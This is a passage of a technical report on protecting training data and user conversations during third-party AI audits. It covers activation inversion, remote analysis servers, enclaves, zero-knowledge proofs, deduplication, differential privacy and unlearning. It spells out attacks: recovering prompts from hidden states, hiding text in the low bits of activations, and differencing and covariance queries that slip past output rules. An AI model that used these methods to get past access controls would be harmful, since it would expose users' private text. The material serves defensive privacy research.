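Activations also reveal the text that produced them. Auditors who run their own prompts through a model learn nothing about anyone else's text by inverting the activations. But they may also want activations from real use, for instance to train a classifier that detects jailbreaks as they happen. A developer might send stored activations instead of transcripts, believing that this hides what users wrote. Those activations could come from conversations the developer has trained on or plans to train on.

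In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability 1 in standard models that start from random weights and train by gradient descent. The difference could still be too small to measure, so they also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the closest pair of states was 0.62 apart, while their threshold for a match was one millionth.

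They then built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt. It needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer. The state at position t depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker who has recovered the earlier tokens needs to find only the token v for which

‖h_t − h_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, v)‖ ≤ ε,

where h_t is the stored state, the second term is the state that the model computes with v in that position, and ε allows for rounding. The attacker finds the first token, uses it to find the second, and so on. SipIt uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

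On GPT-2, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. Each was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when trying candidates at random. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, another open model, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. If the time grows in proportion to length, recovering a 1,000-token conversation from Llama would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor, which is slow but practical for a valuable target.

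An attacker can also tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a slower method on GPT-2 that recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. When it chose a wrong token, the computed states stopped matching the stored ones from that position on, which made the error easy to see. Most mistakes involved common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. When they ran SipIt on 100 prompts of the same kind, it recovered all of them.

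*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack most relevant to audits and names a dishonest safety auditor as a possible attacker. The auditor is allowed to see hidden states, secretly keeps them and later inverts them to recover the input. The researchers recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The recovered text had a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100, and a text with some wrong words can still reveal a patient's condition.

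Withholding the weights doesn't prevent an auditor from recovering inputs. Dong and colleagues also considered an auditor who can see hidden states but not weights. The auditor runs their own texts through the model, collects the hidden states, and trains a second model to translate them back into text. On inputs of about 1,000 tokens, this attack scored up to 81.6, close to the attack that used the weights. If the developer built its model on a public one, the auditor may also be able to use the public model's weights instead.

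Sharing only late layers doesn't reliably protect inputs either. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives examples of prompts recovered from the vectors entering layer 37. In one, the attack recovered most of a paragraph about a music video, with errors such as "directs" for "directed".

Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding the numbers and adding noise. None stopped the attack that doesn't need the model's weights without making the model much less useful. An auditor would face a similar trade-off, since noise strong enough to hide the text could also hide the pattern a jailbreak classifier is meant to detect.

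A developer should therefore treat stored activations of user conversations as it treats the conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or sends hidden states is in effect handling the users' exact words and should have the same obligations as someone handling the text. An auditor who isn't allowed to read a transcript shouldn't receive its activations. When a user deletes a conversation, the developer and the auditor should delete the activations too, or the text will remain recoverable. The same rules should apply to the temporary caches that chat systems keep to avoid reprocessing earlier messages, because these caches hold similar internal values for every token.

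Reduced forms of activations may be safer, but developers shouldn't assume they are. The proof covers even a single hidden state from the end of a conversation, although Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover the text from that alone. They cite earlier work that recovered approximate text from sentence embeddings and next-token probabilities. Sparse autoencoder features are also risky, because an auditor with the autoencoder can convert them back into approximate hidden states. A jailbreak classifier's accuracy over thousands of conversations reveals much less about any one of them. If the auditor needs individual activations, the developer can produce them from invented conversations or from conversations that users agreed to share.

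## Remote servers that run the auditor's code and filter the results

A developer can keep activations, gradients and documents on its own machines and still let an auditor study them. The auditor sends code to a server, which runs it and returns only results that meet agreed rules. Statisticians call such a machine a remote analysis server. Casper and colleagues' de facto white-box access already leaves the weights with the developer. But without rules about results, an auditor could use it to run most of the attacks described so far and download whatever data the attacks recovered.

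### From mock data to a released result

Auditors can't look at the data their code will run on, so they need something to practise on. A typical audit would go like this:

1. The developer supplies a small or untrained mock model with the same interface as the real one, and invented records in the same format as the real ones.
2. The auditor writes code and fixes its errors on the mock versions.
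3. The auditor submits the code and explains what it measures. Software, staff or both check it.
4. The server runs the code on the real model and data.
5. The server compares the result with its rules, then releases it, refuses it or holds it for a person to check.

An auditor might want to know whether a model can identify which of its users are children. The auditor submits code that trains a probe on activations from real conversations, and gets back the probe's accuracy, say 91%. Neither the conversations nor the activations leave the server. However, if the developer generates the mock records with a model trained on the real ones, that model may reproduce real text.

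Health researchers have worked in similar ways for years. A trusted research environment is a secure computing system in which approved researchers analyse patient records, and staff check the results before releasing them. In OpenSAFELY, an English system launched in 2020, researchers write code on dummy patient data, and the system runs it on real medical records that they never see. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project begun in 2009 for studies whose data are held by several institutions. The analyst sends commands, and each institution's server runs them on its own patient records and returns only summary statistics. In most cases, the combined result is mathematically identical to one from pooling all the records.

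PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, brings this procedure to AI companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data. The researchers proposed to test whether the recommendation algorithm favored suggestive videos, and Dailymotion reviewed their code and let it run. The researchers found no disproportionate amplification of highly suggestive videos and never saw the underlying data. But Dailymotion could have refused any question, and a developer with that power can block questions that might hurt its reputation, even if they wouldn't expose its data.

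*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tools for research on model internals. With NNsight, a researcher writes Python code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in a model. NNsight turns the code into a graph of mathematical operations that shows which results feed into which. It can check on the researcher's own computer that array sizes are compatible, using a description of the model without its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service based at Northeastern University, then inserts the graph into a run of the real model and returns only the values the researcher marked to be saved.

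Researchers can use the service for free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It hosts open models, so there has been little reason to hide anything, and users can save almost any value. The design would still suit a stricter server, because software can check a graph of known operations much more easily than an arbitrary program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this design with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

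### Rules about code, groups and people

The most basic restriction is a list of allowed operations. DataSHIELD runs on the statistical language R, but analysts can use only functions that the data's custodian has approved. There is no equivalent of R's print command, which would display patient records. The regression functions don't return each patient's predicted value and error, because adding the two would give the patient's true value. An audit server could likewise allow "train a probe" and leave out "return this document". Such a list stops auditors from copying data directly or running code that sends it elsewhere.

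A minimum group size blocks results that describe one person. By default, DataSHIELD blocks any table with a cell that represents only one or two people, and any subset of fewer than three records. It also blocks regressions with more than about one parameter for every three records, since such a model could fit individual records closely. Custodians can raise the thresholds, and Avraam and colleagues note that five and ten are common elsewhere. An audit server could return activations only as averages over at least 100 conversations. It should count users rather than conversations, because one person may have written all 100.

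Human reviewers can catch leaks that no rule anticipated, such as a feature label that contains a patient's name. Avraam and colleagues recommend adding a manual check to the automatic ones before anyone publishes results. Reviewers can check tables, charts and short reports this way, but they can't judge a million activations by eye.

Query logs help the custodian find out who caused a leak, though they don't prevent it. In DataSHIELD, only the custodian can read them. A leak that takes a single query looks the same in the log as legitimate work, so the developers have to fix any function that allows one. Attacks that need several queries in a certain order leave a pattern that software can search for. *Federated Time-to-Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* reports no known malicious attack of this kind on the system. This is some evidence that approved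 researchers rarely try one, although a successful attack could have gone unnoticed.

### How much text fits in an activation vector

A developer might let an auditor take activations off the server but no text. That rule doesn't keep text in by itself. In a model with a hidden size of 8,192 that stores each number in 16 bits, one activation vector takes up

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits.

Seventeen bits are enough to number every token in a vocabulary of up to 131,072, so the vector has room for

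131,072 / 17 ≈ 7,700 tokens,

or about 5,800 words. The auditor's program could read a confidential document on the server, write its token numbers into an array of the right size, and return the array as an "activation". It could fit in even more by compressing the text with a public language model. If that model's average loss on the text is 2, each token takes about 2.9 bits, and the same vector holds about 45,000 tokens.

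A program can hide text in real activations, even if the server checks that the numbers look like activations. For example, the program could overwrite only the last two bits of each number. In the BF16 format, this changes each number by a little over 2% at most, so the vector still looks normal, but it now carries 16,384 bits of hidden text, or about 960 tokens.

A better fix is to have the developer's code compute the activations and to prevent the auditor's code from altering them before release. This stops an auditor from packing arbitrary text into the array. Attacks such as SipIt can still recover the original text from genuine activations, so activations from confidential text should stay on the server. The auditor can receive measurements made from them instead.

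An auditor could copy a document through yes-or-no results by using a program that returns one bit of the text at a time. At 17 bits per token, copying a 1,000-token conversation would take 17,000 results, which software could collect quickly. A cap on output size therefore has to apply to the audit's total output. A three-digit accuracy figure carries about 10 bits, so 100 such figures carry about 1,000 bits, enough for roughly 60 tokens. Many audits could work within a 1,000-bit limit.

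Existing proposals for output caps are meant to protect a model's weights, and a cap that does so may do almost nothing to protect the training data. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) suggests limiting downloads so that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take more than five years, but a single day's allowance could hold about 470 million tokens of text.

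### How permitted answers combine into a leak

Two harmless answers can isolate one record. Suppose a server reports a model's average loss on any group of at least 100 clinic notes. An auditor asks about 101 notes and gets 2.490, then asks about the same notes without one patient's and gets 2.500. The loss on the missing note is

101 × 2.490 − 100 × 2.500 = 1.49,

give or take 0.1 for rounding. That is far below the average, which suggests that the model trained on the note. Both questions satisfied the minimum group size. This is a differencing attack, and the same subtraction works on counts, averages and activations.

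Rounding the averages to one decimal place would make this estimate useless, since the error would grow to about 10 in either direction. The server could also sort the notes into fixed groups in advance and answer questions only about whole groups. Refusing questions that closely resemble earlier ones is less reliable, because two auditors could each ask one of two similar questions, and a longer series of questions can isolate a record even if no two are nearly the same.

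Small errors in the answers don't protect a database that answers enough questions, as Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Suppose a server stores one secret bit for each of n people, where 1 means that the person has a certain disease. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have the disease, and every answer is within E of the truth. After asking about every possible group, the attacker picks any list of bits c that fits all the answers to within E. In the group of people whom c wrongly marks as ill, the true count is zero, so the server's answer was at most E. Since c fits that answer to within E, the group has at most 2E people. The same reasoning applies to the people whom c wrongly marks as healthy, so c is wrong about at most 4E people in total.

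With 10,000 people and answers within 25 of the truth, the attacker would be right about at least 99% of them. Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. It needs about n(log n)² random questions and recovers nearly all the bits if the errors are much smaller than √n, which is 100 in this example. A server that accepts varied questions therefore has to limit how many it answers or make its answers quite inaccurate.

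Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, used the same principle against DataSHIELD. A covariance measures how two lists of numbers vary together, and epidemiologists compute covariances all the time. For a secret list x of n patient values and another list y, it is

Cov(x, y) = [y · x − n · mean(x) · mean(y)] / (n − 1).

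The attacker uploads a list y of random numbers and asks for its covariance with x, the list of n secret values. The server also reports the mean of x, so the attacker can work out y · x, which gives one linear equation in those values. Repeating this with n different random lists gives n equations, enough to solve for every patient's value. Huth and colleagues tested this on the body mass indexes of 250 synthetic patients. The largest error in a recovered value was two trillionths. Each query covered all 250 patients, so the minimum group size did not block the attack.

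Adding random noise to the answers only slowed the attack. If the attacker repeats it R times and averages the results, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, so 100 runs reduce it to a tenth. A server could return the same noisy answer to a repeated question, but the attacker can upload new random lists for each run.

Huth and colleagues recommended removing analysts' ability to store their own vectors on the server, and DataSHIELD's default setting now blocks the functions that allow this. The default still permits the subsetting functions that differencing attacks use, so a custodian must choose a stricter setting to block them. Platforms that accept users' own code, including PySyft, rely on reviewers to spot the attack. It can be hard to spot, because Huth and colleagues showed how to hide it in an ordinary-looking regression with the random list written into the code.

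An audit server could have the same weakness. A linear probe's score on a hidden state h is the dot product w · h, where w holds the probe's weights. Suppose the server keeps h secret but reports the score of any probe the auditor uploads. With 8,192 independent probes, the auditor can solve for all 8,192 numbers in h, then use an inversion attack to recover the text. Fewer scores might be enough, since the auditor only has to tell the possible tokens apart. This follows from the algebra, though it is not a published attack on an audit server. The developer can guard against it by having the server train the probes itself and report only their accuracy over many conversations.

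Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of results, can control the total leakage. Each noisy answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the server stops answering when the budget runs out. This stopped the covariance attack at every noise level that Huth and colleagues tested, but it also blocked legitimate research, because a single covariance could use up the whole budget. Audits that cover huge numbers of conversations may fare better, because removing one conversation barely changes an average over a million, so a little noise hides it. But a privacy budget is poorly suited to searching for rare events, since noise that hides any single conversation also hides the only one in which the model threatened a user.

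Group sizes and privacy budgets apply to the records that a query reads, but not to text stored in the weights. A model can reproduce a memorized letter in a run that reads no records. The server could compare outgoing text with the training data and block long matches, but only the developer has the data needed for this check. Near-exact copies might still get through, and the auditor can infer from a blocked output that the text was probably in the training data. Returning only scores for the model's answers avoids both problems, but then the auditor can't read the answers.

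### Checking trained models before they leave

Auditors may want to export something they trained on the server, such as a probe or a fine-tuned adapter. Health researchers may likewise want to publish a diagnostic model they trained on patient records. Rules for checking tables are little help in deciding whether such a model can be released, because it may consist of thousands of numbers, none of which is a count of patients.

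GRAIMATTER, a British project that published its recommendations in 2022, advised research environments to treat trained models as possible stores of patient data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training records to compare with each new patient, and a support vector machine keeps the records closest to the boundary between its categories. A decision tree can isolate one patient on a branch if its settings allow very small groups. The project also recommended testing models with simulated attacks before releasing them.

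A later project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), built tools for this work. For tables and regressions, its software runs disclosure checks as the researcher produces each result, and a human checker sees which results failed and why. For trained models, it flags risky settings and runs attacks, including LiRA. It also tests whether an attacker could guess a missing detail in a patient's record. The checker uses the attacks' success rates to help decide whether to release the model.

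LiRA is impractical for frontier language models, but a probe is so small that training 256 shadow probes takes little computation. A low attack success rate would be good evidence against accidental leakage, but it wouldn't rule out deliberate leakage, because an auditor who controls the training code could write text into the probe's weights, as they could into an activation vector. Adapters need more testing than probes because they can store whole passages, and the health tools are mainly for small models trained on tables. If the auditor needs only the probe's accuracy, the probe can stay on the server.

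### What enclaves hide, and from whom

On an ordinary remote server, the developer can see the auditor's test questions and could later train a model to pass them. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the right model. A secure enclave can help with both problems. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside, and each party can check the fingerprint before sending data.

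*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a developer and an auditor can share an enclave. The developer uploads weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor uploads test questions and evaluation code. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs it and sends the result to whomever they agreed on. Either side can hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out. Both still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them.

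Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried an early version in 2024. Beers and Toner report that the design hid the model's weights from the institute and the biology questions from Anthropic, although Anthropic could see the evaluation code. The evaluation took less than two hours. However, the test used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't achieve the main goal of protecting two organizations' real secrets.

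A 2026 pilot did use confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts on topics such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues report that Google couldn't replace all its proprietary code with open-source functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. They also note that Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signed report, which weakens the assumption that the cloud company has no reason to help the developer.

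In terms of training data exposure, the pilot gave AVERI a form of black-box access that Google couldn't observe. AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers, so if Gemini had recited a private letter, AVERI would have received it without Google knowing. Hiding the auditor's questions from the developer also removes its query logs and human review, two of the restrictions that could catch an extraction attack. An enclave protects data during processing, but it doesn't filter out answers that reveal training data. The parties have to build that filter into the code they approve, for example by grading the answers inside the enclave and releasing only the scores.

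The same limits apply when an auditor works with activations inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe tests by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. The enclave slowed the model by about a third while researchers read its activations, compared with 5% to 7% in normal use. Most of the extra delay came from the way the interpretability software ran the model, and better software could reduce it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining an enclave with a standard interface to model internals and controls on what leaves the enclave. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

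An AI model could also read the confidential material in place of a human auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries of information too sensitive to share, and the forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model as the auditor inside an enclave. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an enclave-based auditing system that still calls on outside AI services, which might receive some of the material. Even if all the processing stays inside the enclave, a summary can quote the text it summarizes. Answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions would leak much less than a free-form report, but would leave less room for unexpected findings.

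### Audits by mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data while revealing nothing except that the statement is true. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data or weights without disclosing them, then runs an agreed calculation and produces a proof that the auditor can check against the commitment. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) applies this method to both training data and weights. Unlike an enclave, the method doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but the developer normally sees the auditor's questions.

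| | Ordinary remote server | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it hide the weights from the auditor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it hide the test questions from the developer? | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Can the auditor verify what ran? | No | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, by mathematics |
| Does it stop revealing answers? | Only with added rules | Only with added rules | Only with a careful choice of statement |

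The main drawback is the computation required. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the results of 1,000 test prompts would take about ten days, and frontier models are much larger.

Another kind of proof reduces the number of answers an auditor must examine. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) covers claims about averages, such as how often a model gives harmful answers to automatically generated prompts. To check such a claim to within a margin of g, the developer evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 cases for the developer and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. The auditor might still find memorized text in those 100 answers, but would have far fewer chances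 than with all 10,000.

A zero-knowledge proof can also expose a person if the statement it proves is sensitive, for example that a named patient's file is in an addiction clinic's dataset.

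## Reducing what the model has memorized before the audit

Remote servers and output limits restrict what an auditor can do with a model. A developer can also reduce how much training text the model has memorized by cleaning the data, changing the training method or editing the weights after training. Unlike restrictions on auditors, these measures also protect the data from customers and from anyone who steals the model. They don't protect documents or activations that the developer stores separately.

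### Deleting repeated text

Models memorize repeated passages most readily, so developers usually start by deleting duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built two tools for this. The first finds exact repeats. It joins all the documents into one long string, takes the text that runs from each position to the end, and sorts these pieces alphabetically. Two copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single scan finds every repeat of 50 tokens or more. The second tool finds documents that are nearly identical. It represents each document as the set of its five-token sequences and estimates the overlap between two sets A and B,

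J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

from short fingerprints, which avoids comparing every pair of documents in full.

In C4, a widely used collection of web text, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original and cleaned versions of C4, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this share to 0.189%, and removing exact repeats reduced it to 0.138%. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well, so developers give up very little by removing duplicates.

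Exact matching misses copies that differ slightly, such as a form letter sent to different people. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such copies matter. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide which to add to a model's training data, along with altered copies. They then used a membership attack to compare the effect of altered copies with that of exact ones. A copy with 10 tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much memorization as an exact copy, and even one with half its tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much.

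A few changes to a passage are enough to get it past a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, four replacements spread evenly through a 100-token passage were usually enough. The attack reached an AUC of about 0.87 with ten copies that each had four replacements, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy.

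Removing near-duplicate documents helps with form letters, but similar passages can also appear in documents that otherwise have little in common. In SlimPajama, a public dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about 10% of the tokens changed. Finding near-duplicates also takes a lot of computation. *FOLD* (2026) describes it as the main way to clean text datasets but hard to scale, especially when a dataset keeps growing.

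Deduplication does little to protect a secret that appears only once. Lee and colleagues warn that developers can't rely on it to remove bank passwords or medical records, which they should keep out of training data.

### Filtering out personal data

Software can recognize email addresses and phone numbers by their format, and can identify likely names from context. The developer then deletes them from the training data or replaces them with placeholders. The software misses some personal data, and a model for hospitals may need to learn from text that contains it.

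Removing some people's data can also expose other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two newer models on text containing real email addresses, each of which appeared once. When they removed some addresses and retrained, the model memorized others it had not memorized before. Adding new addresses increased memorization of existing ones by as much as 7.5 times.

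Some memorized email addresses, up to a third in some settings, became extractable only after the model had trained on other text. Text containing similar names usually triggered this. For 177 of these addresses, Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text from the later training data and repeated that training. The model then no longer reproduced 167 of them. A developer that tests for leaks before an audit could therefore miss addresses that become extractable when the auditor fine-tunes the model on ordinary emails.

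### Differential privacy

Filtering depends on recognizing what is sensitive. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

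When ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given kind of model whether or not the data includes the record. The term δ allows for a tiny chance of a larger difference.

The standard way to achieve this in a neural network is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which applies it to patient records, explains that it limits each record's influence on the model and then adds noise to obscure what remains. At each step, the training system:

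1. Computes a separate gradient g_i for each example in the batch.
2. Shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which is called clipping.
3. Adds up the gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B.

The resulting update is

g̃ = (1/B) [ Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + noise ],

where the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σC. Without clipping, one unusual record could have such a large gradient that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The developer then calculates ε from σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

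This guarantee limits membership inference directly. Take any attack that examines a trained model and decides whether to flag record x, and let O be the set of models for which it does. If x was in the training data, the probability that the model falls in O is the true positive rate. If x was not, it is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

a bound that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use to connect the theory to real attacks. For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If δ is negligible, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate can find at most 0.74% of members. At a 1% false positive rate the limit is 7.4%, well below the 24.3% that Wang and colleagues' gradient attack found in an ordinary model.

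The bound holds against an attacker who has the weights, unlimited computation and every other training record. It normally covers checkpoints too, because the usual calculation of ε assumes the attacker sees every noisy update. It doesn't cover new gradients or activations that the developer computes from a stored document.

With ε = 2, a flag can still multiply the odds of membership by up to 7.39. A 1% prior chance that a person is in a clinic's dataset could rise to about 7%, and a 50% chance could rise to 88%.

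### What VaultGemma protects and what it loses

Google used differential privacy throughout the training of VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To test for memorization, the developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

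VaultGemma answered 11.24% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, far below the 39.75% for a Gemma 3 model of similar size. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training method, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Noise interferes more with training in large models. With VaultGemma's settings and a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 19,000C. The sum of the 518,000 clipped gradients in a batch could reach 518,000C only if they all pointed the same way, and in practice it is much shorter. Adding weights increases the noise but not the maximum length of the sum, so developers have to use small models and enormous batches. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, a huge amount for a model of its size.

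No larger language model trained this way from the start seems to have appeared since. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still cites VaultGemma.

The guarantee protects individual sequences, so a person or fact that appears in several sequences is less protected. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but generally can supply one that occurs in many. The guarantee weakens quickly as a sequence is repeated, because for k copies the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). The table shows the resulting limit on how well an attacker can tell whether all the copies were in the training data.

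| Sequences containing the same secret | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 or more | No limit |

VaultGemma's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. These are worst cases, and the lack of detectable memorization suggests that real leakage is much lower. If a developer knows which records belong to which person, it can instead limit the influence of everything from that person, but this requires adding more noise.

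A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only in fine-tuning, where the data is often more exposed. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, this helps protect the notes but not anything the model memorized in pretraining. It also doesn't replace filtering. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) found that differentially private fine-tuning greatly reduced leaks of personal data but did not eliminate them, and recommended removing personal details as well.

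### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Another change to training aims only to stop word-for-word copying. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which excludes some tokens of each passage from the training loss. The model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess them to reproduce the passage. If 25 of a passage's 50 tokens are excluded and the model has an 80% chance of guessing each one, its chance of reproducing all 50 is about 0.4%, even if it has learned the others perfectly.

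The goldfish loss has worked on large models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested it on models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and exact copying fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training data. Copying by the larger model still rose slightly, probably because it had already memorized the omitted tokens in earlier training. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, used the goldfish loss in pretraining. Their report, *Apertus* (2025), argues that prevention is safer than relying on chat training to suppress recitation, since fine-tuning can undo that suppression. But the goldfish loss offers no mathematical guarantee, and a membership attack can still use the tokens the model was trained to predict.

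### Unlearning

Developers may discover after training that a model has memorized something it shouldn't have. Retraining without the text is expensive, so they may try unlearning, which changes the existing weights to remove particular knowledge. The simplest version reverses training:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇ℓ(θ_old; D_forget),

where D_forget is the text to remove and η sets the size of the step. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting that text. Large steps also damage other abilities, so developers keep the changes small.

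Small changes to a model's weights are easy to undo by accident. Many developers store each weight in four bits to make a model cheaper to run, which means rounding it to one of 16 values. If two neighboring values are 0.10 and 0.20, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.12 to 0.14, the old and new weights both round to 0.10 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) identifies this as the reason rounding can restore behavior close to what it was before unlearning.

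In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Models that passed tests of forgetting at 16 bits regained some of the removed content when their weights were rounded to four bits, but not when they were rounded to eight. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which four-bit rounding restored up to 83% of the removed content, and proposes making every change to the weights large enough to survive rounding. An auditor with the weights can round them in minutes. The tests on hidden states also showed that a "deleted" fact may still be readable in the middle layers.

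Other methods leave the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that changes activations while the model runs, which makes it resistant to rounding. This could work on a server that the developer controls, but anyone who receives the weights can run the original model.

Removal is more reliable if the developer has planned for it. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each data owner trains a separate module that works alongside a shared public model. Deleting the module removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, provided the same text isn't in the other datasets. When the researchers removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. They also tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics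 data alone, 0.7% from the combined model and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on them. A developer could train only one module on confidential documents and remove it before sharing the weights.

### Editing weights by their curvature

Unlearning usually requires a list of what to forget, and a developer rarely knows everything a model has memorized. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a method that doesn't need one. The loss on a memorized passage tends to rise sharply when the weights move in certain directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. When the loss is averaged over many texts, it looks almost flat along those directions but stays curved along the ones the model uses for many kinds of text.

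The researchers estimated this average curvature for a weight matrix W from the activations entering it and the gradients leaving it. They used these estimates to split W into components, ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, they edited only three of the 32 layers. The table compares the result with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that was given a list of training passages to forget. Neither method used the historical quotes.

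| | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorized historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

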